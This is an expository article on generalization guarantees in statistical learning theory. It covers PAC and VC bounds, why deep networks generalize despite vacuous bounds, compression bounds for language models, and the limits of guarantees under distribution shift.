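# Generalization guarantees in statistical learning theory and their dependence on the i.i.d. assumption

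## What PAC learning and VC bounds guarantee, and where they use the i.i.d. assumption

Statistical learning theory uses mathematics to study when a prediction rule learned from examples will keep working on new cases. Its main results are generalization guarantees, which are theorems that limit, with a stated probability, how much worse a rule can perform on new cases than on the data that produced it. The theory has two starting points, *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) and *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). The second paper added a definition of learning that takes computing time into account.

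Nearly all of these theorems assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same probability distribution, and that new cases come from that distribution too. The proofs use independence and identical distribution for different purposes, and the difference matters a good deal when a rule is used somewhere other than where it was learned.

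### Training error and true risk

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the problem with a visitor to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The visitor buys some at the market, records the colour and softness of each, and tastes them. Each papaya gives one example, which consists of an input (colour and softness) and a label (tasty or not). The theory assumes that the examples come from a probability distribution D over pairs of input and label. D describes how common each kind of papaya is on the island and how likely each kind is to be tasty. Soft orange fruit may be common and rock-hard brown fruit rare, and of two papayas that look and feel alike, one may be tasty and the other not. The visitor's only information about D is the sample of papayas from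 the market.

A learning algorithm takes the sample and returns a rule from its hypothesis class H, the set of rules it can return. For papayas, H might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two". A rule's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true risk is the probability that it errs on a fresh draw from D. The generalization gap is the true risk minus the training error. The visitor cares about the true risk but can compute only the training error, and so needs a bound on the gap.

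If H is too rich, there is no such limit. For example, a rule that memorizes gives every papaya in the sample its recorded label and calls all others bad. Its training error is zero, but if half the island's papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its true risk is one half. Even a sensible H cannot guarantee success, because the sample may be unrepresentative. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, a visitor could by chance pick only bad ones and conclude that all the papayas are bad.

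### Valiant's definition and the modern one

Valiant studied the learning of Boolean concepts, which are yes-or-no functions of true-or-false features. The learner can request positive examples of the concept, drawn at random from a distribution D "determined arbitrarily by nature". It can also ask an oracle, such as a human expert, whether a given case fits the concept. A class of concepts is learnable if a single algorithm succeeds for every concept in the class and every distribution D. To succeed, the algorithm must, for any chosen h and with probability at least 1 − 1/h, return a program that has no false positives and whose false negatives have a total probability of at most 1/h under D. Its running time may grow only polynomially in h, the number of features and the size of the program to be learned. Valiant proved that some restricted classes of logical formulas are learnable. Evidence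 from cryptography suggests that the class of all functions computable by small circuits is not, since a good cipher is easy to compute but infeasible to reconstruct from examples.

A guarantee can hold for an arbitrary D because the distribution that supplies the examples also weights the errors. Valiant illustrates this with an urn that holds a vast number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the probability is better than 1 − 1/h that the types seen so far make up all but a fraction 1/h of the urn. With ten types and h = 100, that is 2,921 draws. Several types may still be missing from the sample, but they are then rare in the urn, so the learner will seldom meet them if the next draw comes from the same urn.

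The modern definition replaces h with two separate numbers, ε and δ, allows errors in both directions and usually doesn't limit running time. A class H is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if there is an algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m i.i.d. examples, the algorithm returns a rule whose true risk is within ε of the best in H. This is the "agnostic" version. An older version assumes that some rule in H makes no errors, so the returned rule's true risk is at most ε.

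The probability 1 − δ applies to the learning procedure over all the samples it might receive, so a learner that has drawn a highly unrepresentative sample gets no warning. A single sample size must also work for every distribution D, which is why textbooks call the result "distribution-free". However, D must be the same in training and in use.

### From one rule to a million

For a finite class the proof takes only two steps. Begin with one rule h, fixed before anyone looks at the data. On each example it is either wrong (1) or right (0), and the average of these numbers over many draws from D is its true risk. Its training error is the average over the m examples at hand. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent quantities between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value:

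P(|training error − true risk| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

For ε = 0.05, the right-hand side falls below 5% at m = 738.

But a learning algorithm does not fix its rule in advance. It searches H for a rule that fits, and a long search turns up lucky ones. Suppose H held a million rules, each no better than a coin toss. On a sample of 20 papayas, each would have a chance of about one in a million of scoring perfectly, so one perfect score would be no surprise, and the algorithm would return the rule that had it. The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any rule in H has a training error more than ε away from its true risk is at most

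2|H| exp(−2mε²)

where |H| is the number of rules. This is no more than δ as soon as

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln(40,000,000), about 17.5, and the denominator is 0.005, which gives about 3,500 examples. That is less than five times the number for a single rule. Making the class a thousand times larger would add only about 1,400 examples, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the class size.

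On all but a fraction δ of samples, the training error of *every* rule in H is within ε of its true risk. This property is called uniform convergence, and it holds however the algorithm chooses its rule. It also yields the PAC guarantee. If all the training errors are accurate to within ε/2, the rule with the lowest training error has a true risk at most ε/2 above that training error. The best rule in H has a training error at most ε/2 above its own true risk, so the two rules differ in true risk by at most ε. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of examples needed, so getting within 5 percentage points of the best of a million rules takes about 14,000 examples. The older version of the guarantee, which assumes that some rule in H is perfect, needs only ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples, or about 340 here.

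### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Most classes of interest are infinite. For example, infinitely many straight lines could divide the colour–softness plane into tasty and not tasty, and the union bound over rules gives no useful bound for them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead count the different labellings that the rules can produce on a finite set of points, since two lines that label the sample identically have the same training error.

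A class of rules *shatters* a set of points if it contains a rule for every possible yes/no labelling of those points. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For lines in the plane, the VC dimension is 3. If three points do not lie on one line, a suitably placed line can produce each of their eight labellings, given a choice of which side counts as yes. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. More generally, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) note in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that flat boundaries in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1.

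A family of rules with only one adjustable parameter can have infinite VC dimension, so the VC dimension does not simply count parameters. One example is the family of rules that answer yes at x wherever sin(θx) is positive. For any number d, this family shatters some set of d points, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David indicate how to build one. The 2^d possible labellings form the columns of a table of zeros and ones, with one row for each point. Each point is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion is its row, with a final 1 added so that the sine is never zero. Setting θ to 2^k·π makes the sine positive exactly at the points whose kth binary digit is 0, so every labelling can be produced by choosing k. A perfect fit to such points is no evidence that the rule will predict well, since some value of θ would have fitted them whatever their labels had been.

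If a class has finite dimension d, Sauer's lemma shows that it produces at most (em/d)^d different labellings on m points, once m is at least d (here e is 2.718…). On 10,000 points, lines can produce fewer than 750 billion of the 2^10,000 possible labellings, and the natural logarithm of 750 billion is only about 27.

A union bound over labellings cannot be applied yet, because the true risk depends on all of D and not only on the sample. The textbook proof therefore replaces the true risk with the error on a second, imaginary sample of m fresh draws. If training error and true risk are far apart for some rule, the errors on the two samples are probably far apart too, and comparing those errors involves only 2m points. The proof then randomly swaps the ith real example with the ith imaginary one. This step relies on both halves of the i.i.d. assumption, since the swap leaves the probabilities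 unchanged only because the two examples come from the same distribution and are independent of the rest.

Building on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work, Blumer and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. To see why finiteness is necessary, suppose that the class H shatters a set of 2m points and that D is uniform over them. A learner with m examples has seen at most half of the points, and every labelling of the others still fits some rule in H. For any learner, there is therefore a labelling that some rule in H fits perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of a true risk of 12.5% or more. If the VC dimension is infinite, this happens at every sample size.

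The equivalence applies to sample sizes fixed in advance for the whole class. The class of convex polygons with any number of sides has infinite VC dimension, but Blumer and colleagues describe efficient algorithms that learn it if the sample can grow with the number of sides of the target polygon.

For a class of finite dimension d, Mohri, in the lecture *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, gives a bound with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

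true risk ≤ training error + √(2d ln(em/d)/m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For lines in the plane (d = 3), with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 0.074 and 0.012. A line that misclassifies 4% of the 10,000 papayas in the sample therefore has a true risk of at most about 12.6%. An older form of the bound, which Mohri also gives, adds 16.4 percentage points instead of 8.6. Both bounds have to hold for every distribution and every rule in the class, so the gap between training error and true risk is likely to be much smaller in an ordinary case.

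The bound depends mainly on the ratio of the VC dimension d to the number of examples m. With 10,000 examples, the bound exceeds 100% and becomes vacuous when d reaches about 1,800. Modern deep networks are far past that point, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) observe in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*.

### Testing a finished model

Holding some examples out of training gives a much simpler guarantee. The trained model is one fixed rule, and if the held-out examples played no part in producing it, the bound needs no correction for the search over rules. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends this as the standard way to report results. If a model's true risk is p, the probability that it classifies m independent test cases all correctly is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). For p above ln(1/δ)/m, that probability is below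 δ. So a model with no errors in 1,000 test cases has, with 95% confidence, a true risk below ln(20)/1,000, or about 0.3%. When there are some errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the true risk is below about 8.9% with the same confidence.

Neither calculation depends on H. The model may be a line, a network with a trillion parameters or a rule that somebody made up, and its VC dimension may be infinite. But the test data must be kept out of training, and the person who builds the model has to commit to it without knowledge of the test cases. Someone who tries 1,000 models on the same test set and keeps the best is searching again, so the union bound applies with |H| = 1,000, and the margin of error on 1,000 test cases grows from about 4 percentage points to about 7.

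For a model that already exists, this is usually the better guarantee. The VC bound can be used before training to judge whether a low training error will indicate a low error on new data, given the hypothesis class and the amount of training data.

### What each half of the assumption contributes

When examples are independent, their average over a large sample is likely to be close to its expected value. The held-out guarantee uses independence to multiply the probabilities of m separate successes into (1 − p)^m, and Hoeffding's inequality also requires it. Suppose the 1,000 test cases are 50 papayas photographed 20 times each, and the model treats all photographs of one fruit alike. The test then has only 50 independent trials, and a perfect score puts the true risk below 6%, not 0.3%.

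Milder forms of dependence weaken the guarantee but still leave a usable theorem. Langford gives the example of a rain forecast, where the weather on neighbouring days is related but independence is a fair approximation for days that are well apart. If days at least a week apart were exactly independent, a forecaster could keep every seventh day of a 7,000-day record and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the remaining 1,000. Probabilists have proved related inequalities for sequences in which the dependence fades gradually. There too, m examples count as some smaller number, and more data makes up for the difference.

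The assumption that examples are identically distributed has a different role, which an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook shows by dropping it and keeping independence. Each input x_i comes from its own distribution D_i, and one rule in a finite class supplies all the labels. The i.i.d. proof still works almost unchanged, and it shows that, with high probability, any rule in the class with zero training error has low risk under the *average* of D_1, …, D_m. Errors still concentrate, but around the risk under this mixture of past distributions. That risk is the probability of an error in use only if the next case comes from the same mixture.

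Suppose 90% of the visitor's papayas come from one farm and 10% from another, and the learned rule is always right about fruit from the large farm and right half the time about fruit from the small one. Its risk on the mixture is 5%, and with a few thousand papayas the training error will be close to that. If the large farm then closes, the rule will be wrong half the time. The theorem still holds, because it bounds the error on the old mixture, which is still 5%. Even a sample of ten million papayas from the old market would only have given a more precise estimate of that 5%, not of the 50% error after the closure.

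Langford calls independent draws from D the "only unverifiable assumption" of the model. The phrase covers both independence and identical distribution, although they are not equally hard to check. An analyst can look for correlation between successive days in a weather record, or for duplicates in a test set. An analyst can also detect past drift in a record's source, but cannot tell from the record whether the next case will come from the same distribution. For this reason Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the i.i.d. assumption as a substantial assumption of the "uniformity of nature", the philosophers' term for what David Hume argued that experience cannot establish.

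## Why deep networks generalize when the classical bounds are vacuous

A deep network is a prediction rule made of many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. These weights, or parameters, often outnumber the training examples, and the VC bound then exceeds 100%. Yet many such networks do well on held-out cases, which shows that they generalize but not why. One possible explanation was that training reaches only a small part of the hypothesis class, so the capacity that matters is much lower than the parameter count suggests. A 2016 experiment made this explanation hard to believe.

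### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several standard networks with the same method and settings, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data in which every training photograph had a random label, so that there was no relationship between pictures and labels to learn.

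An Inception network, an image-recognition design, with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on both the true labels and the random labels. Its accuracy on the test photographs was 89% after training on the true labels and about 10%, which is chance, after training on the random labels. The 89% came from a run that used random crops of the training photographs. The table compares runs without crops or similar aids.

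| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also fit the true labels perfectly. For Inception, the generalization gap was therefore about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the hypothesis class and the number of examples were the same.

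The result extended beyond small photographs. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task. On CIFAR-10, networks could fit the labels even when pure noise replaced the pictures.

A set of photographs with random labels is an i.i.d. sample from a distribution in which label and picture are independent. A classical bound must hold for every distribution, and its size depends only on the class of rules and the number of examples. It must therefore be large enough to cover the 90-point gap in the random-label run, so it cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that restricting the class to rules that training can reach does not help, because training reached rules that fit the random labels.

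Rademacher complexity, a measure of capacity that is often sharper than the VC dimension, has the same problem. It measures how well a class can fit coin tosses. Take m inputs x₁, …, x_m, toss a fair coin for each to get σ_i = +1 or −1, and find the rule in H whose outputs (also +1 or −1) agree best with the tosses. The complexity is the average agreement over all possible tosses:

R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

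A class with one rule scores 0, since a fixed rule agrees with half the tosses on average. If the best rule typically matches 55% of them, the score is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. A class that can produce every labelling scores 1, the maximum. The corresponding bound is

true risk ≤ training error + 2R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

With R(H) = 1, this bound is over 200%, and a sharper version for yes/no rules, without the factor of 2, is still at least 100%. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, but Zhang and colleagues expect R(H) to be close to 1 on related two-label problems for networks that fit random labels so easily. They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2m + d weights can produce any labelling of m distinct inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network has.

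R(H) depends on the pictures but not their labels, so it has the same value for both versions of the data. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test: a measure with the same value on natural and randomized data cannot explain why a network generalizes on one and not the other.

Another candidate explanation was regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. In their 2016 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found such techniques "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalization. Without any of them, Inception still reached 85.75% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy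 fell more, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Even with dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network fit 91% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

### Benign interpolation and double descent

A rule interpolates if it fits its training data perfectly. Statisticians long took this as a sign of overfitting, because real data contain errors and a perfect fit reproduces them. When an interpolating rule still predicts well, this is called benign interpolation, or benign overfitting.

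When labels are noisy, no valid bound on the gap between training error and true risk can shrink to zero as the data grow if the rule interpolates, meaning that it fits every training label. Suppose a random 10% of labels are wrong, so that even the best possible rule errs on 10% of new cases. An interpolating rule has zero training error and a true risk of at least 10%, so its gap is at least 10 percentage points however large the training set is. Its true risk may still be only slightly above 10%. In the cases mathematicians have worked out, mostly linear models, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which predicts well, and a set of narrow spikes, which fit the noisy training points and hardly affect predictions on new ones.

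Double descent is a related pattern in how test error changes as a model gets more parameters. The error first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts. It peaks around the point where the model can just fit the training data perfectly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Linear models show how this can happen. With as many parameters as data points, there is typically only one exact fit, however much the errors in the data distort it. With more parameters, there are infinitely many exact fits, and gradient descent, the standard training method, picks the one with the smallest weights if it starts from zero, so a larger class can produce a less erratic rule.

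### A bound that depends on the rule

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous models are simple. Wilson (2025) replies in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the measure had existed for decades and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization.

Part of the reply is that other methods behave the same way. In one of Wilson's examples, a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that doubles with each higher power can fit pure noise. When the data follow a simple curve, though, it finds something close to that curve, because the penalty keeps the high-power terms small. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the class excludes almost nothing but the method favors some rules over others. Wilson also traces double descent back to at least 1989.

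The mathematical part is a bound from the 1980s. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each rule h in a finite or countable class a weight P(h), called a prior, such that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The proof uses the union bound, as in the finite case, but allows each rule h a probability δP(h) of a misleading training error instead of giving every rule the same probability. These probabilities sum to at most δ. Setting Hoeffding's exp(−2mt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the ln|H| of the finite case. With unequal weights, the bound for a rule depends on its own weight and training error rather than on the size of the class.

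It is convenient to assign weights by file size. A rule that can be stored in k bits gets the weight 2^(−k), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69k, provided the code is fixed in advance and no file is the beginning of another. (Ordinary compressed files need a small correction of 2 ln k.) The Inception network's 1.65 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, take up about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the square root is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. If a network with the same training error could be stored in 1,000 bytes, the square root would be 0.24. For a network with no training errors, the bound is below 100% only if the file is smaller than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, which is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter.

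Such compression is possible if one trains the network with it in mind. The programmer starts from random weights and lets training change them only along a limited number of random directions. A short list of numbers and the random seed are then enough to rebuild the whole network. Wilson cites a 2022 bound, obtained by such methods, under which a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability. A held-out test would give a tighter figure with less effort, but the compression bound also identifies a property of the network that is enough to make it generalize.

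Unlike Rademacher complexity, the bound can be lower for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on random labels. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten labels takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all usually cannot be compressed into a smaller file. At that size the bound on the error is 107%, which is vacuous. A network trained on the true labels may fit in a much smaller file, because those labels follow from patterns in the pictures.

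PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one rule to a probability distribution Q over rules. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how much information it takes to get from the prior P to Q. If many neighbouring settings of the weights work equally well, Q can spread over them instead of specifying one exactly, which takes fewer bits.

### Bounds for language models

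A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for such models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Besides the models' size, they had to deal with dependence between the tokens in a text, so they treated whole documents as the independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a bounded loss, and this loss has no upper limit, so they mixed a little random guessing into the model's predictions to keep every probability above a fixed minimum.

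For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. But the compression needed to get this bound made the model much worse. Its validation loss was 10.5 bits, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point. It replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it. A collection of text has far more tokens than documents, so the compressed model can be much larger before the bound becomes vacuous. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70 billion parameters of LLaMA2-70B take up roughly 140 billion bits,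 which the bound divides over 1.2 trillion tokens. The resulting bound is 6.39 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. It applies to a model that people used in practice and that was compressed only after training.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the token-level bound with an inequality that takes into account how much the loss varies. They studied models that make the best use of a fixed computing budget, which have about one parameter for every 20 training tokens. Losses here are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Their bound on the gap has four terms:

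gap ≤ C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

V is the number of different tokens, C is the size of the compressed model in nats per training token, and Σ measures the variation in the loss. The third term is the increase in loss from mixing in random guesses, and the quantization gap is the increase in training loss from storing the parameters at lower precision.

In the illustrative example, V is 50,000, so ln V is about 11. At 3 bits per parameter and one parameter per 20 tokens, C is about 1/9. With Σ and the quantization gap both at about 0.1, the terms are 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, so the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, which bounds the expected loss at about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7 on the training data, while the bound guarantees about 1 in 45 and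 guessing gives 1 in 50,000. The bound is far from vacuous but loose, since the actual gap is very small when a model sees its training text only about once.

The token-level bounds also cover less than their names suggest. They limit the average loss on next tokens redrawn from the true distribution after each context in the training data. If the training data contain a news report, the bound covers other ways each sentence could have continued from the words before it. It does not cover a different news report, let alone a different kind of text, such as a contract. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the redrawn loss is still informative because many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence, because that accuracy improves with model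 size and would correlate with almost anything else that does.

The most recent bounds apply to a later stage of training, in which a model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the original model as given and count only the bits needed to describe the change to it. They first train a large change without restriction, then train a student version of the model, with very few adjustable parameters, to imitate the result. In mathematics, programming and two other areas, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the accuracy the models reached. These bounds still require i.i.d. prompts and a prior that does not depend on them, so the original model should not have seen the prompts in its earlier training.

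### Whether simplicity explains the success

Explanations of this kind often cite Occam's razor, saying that the network generalizes because training finds a simple rule among the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has changed its meaning. In classical theory it describes a class of rules with low capacity, which a theorem connects to a small gap between training and test error. Newer accounts use it for an individual rule that has small weights, is smooth or has a short description. They know of no theorem that connects any such property to generalization without an assumption about the problem. Whether a rule counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, since a rule that is short in one code can be long in another.

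In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the less simple rule generalized better, with simplicity measured by the norm (the overall size of a rule's weights). On a collection of handwritten digits, the interpolating linear rule with the smallest norm had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they transformed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

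The proof of Wilson's bound doesn't use simplicity, although the bound looks like the missing theorem because it applies to a single rule and gets tighter as the file gets shorter. The proof works for any weights the analyst fixes in advance. If someone gave half of the total weight to one bizarre network with a billion arbitrary parameters, and it then happened to fit all 50,000 training photographs, its true risk would be at most 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The proof works because few rules can have a large weight (at most 2^k of them can have 2^(−k) or more), and a good fit by one of a few candidates is unlikely to be luck. This is the classical argument about small classes, so Sterkenburg and colleagues regard Wilson's theorem as essentially a version of structural risk minimization, a classical method that trades fit against the capacity of nested classes.

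So the objection does not weaken the guarantee. For a network that fits its data and has a short file, the bound follows from the i.i.d. assumption and a code chosen in advance, without assuming that the world is simple. But the objection does succeed against the theorem as an explanation of generalization, because the theorem does not explain why networks that fit real photographs have short files. Networks can also fit random labels, and then their files need not be short. Wilson's answer is that neural networks and naturally occurring data are both biased toward patterns that a short program can produce. That may well be true, but as Sterkenburg and colleagues say, it is a claim about the data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows that language models have low complexity but does not explain why.

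Wilson partly answers the point about language. A program that translates between two ordinary programming languages takes up a few kilobytes at most, so the choice of language changes a file's size very little. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, the choice makes no practical difference. It matters much more for CIFAR-10, where the whole budget is 18 kilobytes. Adding a 5-kilobyte translator to the 1,000-byte network would raise the square root from 0.24 to 0.58.

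### The assumption that both sides share

Neither side of this dispute questions the i.i.d. assumption, which Sterkenburg and colleagues note is not at stake in the puzzle. The test photographs in the 2016 experiment came from the same collections as the training photographs. Wilson's bound limits the error on the distribution that supplied the training data. The token-level bounds do not require independence, but they are tied even more closely to the training text. An explanation of why photographs and language allow such compressible rules would account for good performance on the training distribution, but it would not extend any guarantee to shifted data.

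Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a different target distribution, but it requires labelled examples from that distribution. If the model was chosen independently of those examples, the compression term disappears and the bound becomes a held-out guarantee for the target. Without such examples, the size of the compressed file does not bound the model's error on the target distribution.

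## What can be proved when the test distribution differs

Suppose that papayas differ only in softness, measured from 0 to 1, and that the visitor considers only threshold rules, which label a fruit tasty (1) if its softness is above some number t and not tasty (0) otherwise. The first market sells papayas with softness spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and every one the visitor tastes there is not tasty. The visitor then goes to a second market, where softness is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The first market is the source distribution, which supplies the labelled training data, and the second is the target distribution, on which the visitor will use the rule. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift.

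If the true threshold is 0.5, every papaya at the second market is tasty, and if it is 1, none is. The training data are the same in both cases, and so are any softness readings the visitor could take at the second market without tasting anything. A rule that labels a papaya there correctly in one case labels it wrongly in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Any learner therefore has an error rate of at least 50% in one of the cases, however large its sample.

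This failure occurs despite two conditions that might seem to prevent it. First, the markets differ only by covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but softness determines taste in the same way at both. Second, in each world some threshold makes no errors at either market, so the joint error λ (the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class achieves) is zero.

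*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general form of the argument, which applies to any set of inputs that the source never produces and the target sometimes does, if nothing constrains the labels of those inputs. When 10% of target inputs lie in such a set, the learner's error is at least 5% in the worse of the two worlds.

### A bound with three terms

The standard bound for this situation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error of a rule h on the source and on the target. Every rule h in the class H satisfies

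ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d(S, T) compares only the inputs. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half the divergence, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules in H.

The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves λ. If h errs on a target case, then either h* errs on it too or the two rules disagree, so

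ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).

By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree on the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Putting these together gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T),

and the first two terms add up to λ.

We can estimate the source error from labelled source data, and the divergence from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. The divergence considers only sets on which two rules in H disagree, which for thresholds are intervals, because we can't reliably estimate the largest difference in probability over *all* sets of inputs from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If H has a finite VC dimension, the sample frequencies are close to the true probabilities for all the disagreement sets at once. For thresholds, with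 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each market, the allowance for sampling error is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The remaining term, λ, depends on the rules' errors on the target distribution, so estimating it requires labeled examples from that distribution. Someone with enough of these examples can test the rule on them directly, as with any held-out set.

In the threshold example, the rule "never tasty" has zero source error, and λ is zero. But the rules with t = 0.5 and t = 1 never disagree at the first market and always disagree at the second, so half the divergence is 1. The bound on target error is therefore 100%, which is vacuous. No smaller bound would hold in every world, because in one of them "never tasty" is always wrong.

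Suppose instead that both markets sell the same mix of fruit, with softness spread evenly from 0 to 1, but fruit above 0.5 is tasty at the first market and bad at the second, and the reverse holds for fruit below 0.5. The divergence is zero, and the rule with t = 0.5 has zero source error but 100% target error. Every rule is right about a given papaya at exactly one of the markets, so λ = 1 and the bound is again 100%. If the labels had not flipped, λ would have been zero and the rule would have been perfect, but the visitor would have had the same data.

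Most later bounds also contain a term that cannot be estimated, judging by those listed in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020). Some bounds replace λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this average is not well defined when the target contains inputs that the source never produces, because the source distribution determines no labels for them. They instead pair each source input with nearby target inputs and compare the labels within pairs. The resulting measure can be estimated, but only with labelled data from both distributions.

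### Which assumptions are enough

The bound suggests that learning succeeds if the divergence and λ are both small. A cleverer algorithm might conceivably manage with less, especially if covariate shift holds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that none can, in the worst case. They considered learners with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and asked which combinations of three assumptions guarantee success:

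| Assumptions | Success guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |

In both negative cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the inputs satisfies the assumptions and gives the learner a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

The two markets with hard and soft fruit show why covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough either. Suppose the softness scale has 1,000 steps, the first market sells only fruit with odd readings, all of it bad, and the second sells only fruit with even readings. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each market's fruit, so half the divergence is only 0.002. No reading occurs at both markets, so covariate shift does not constrain the second market's labels.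 They could be all 0 or all 1, and the visitor's data would be the same. If they are all 1, λ is 0.998.

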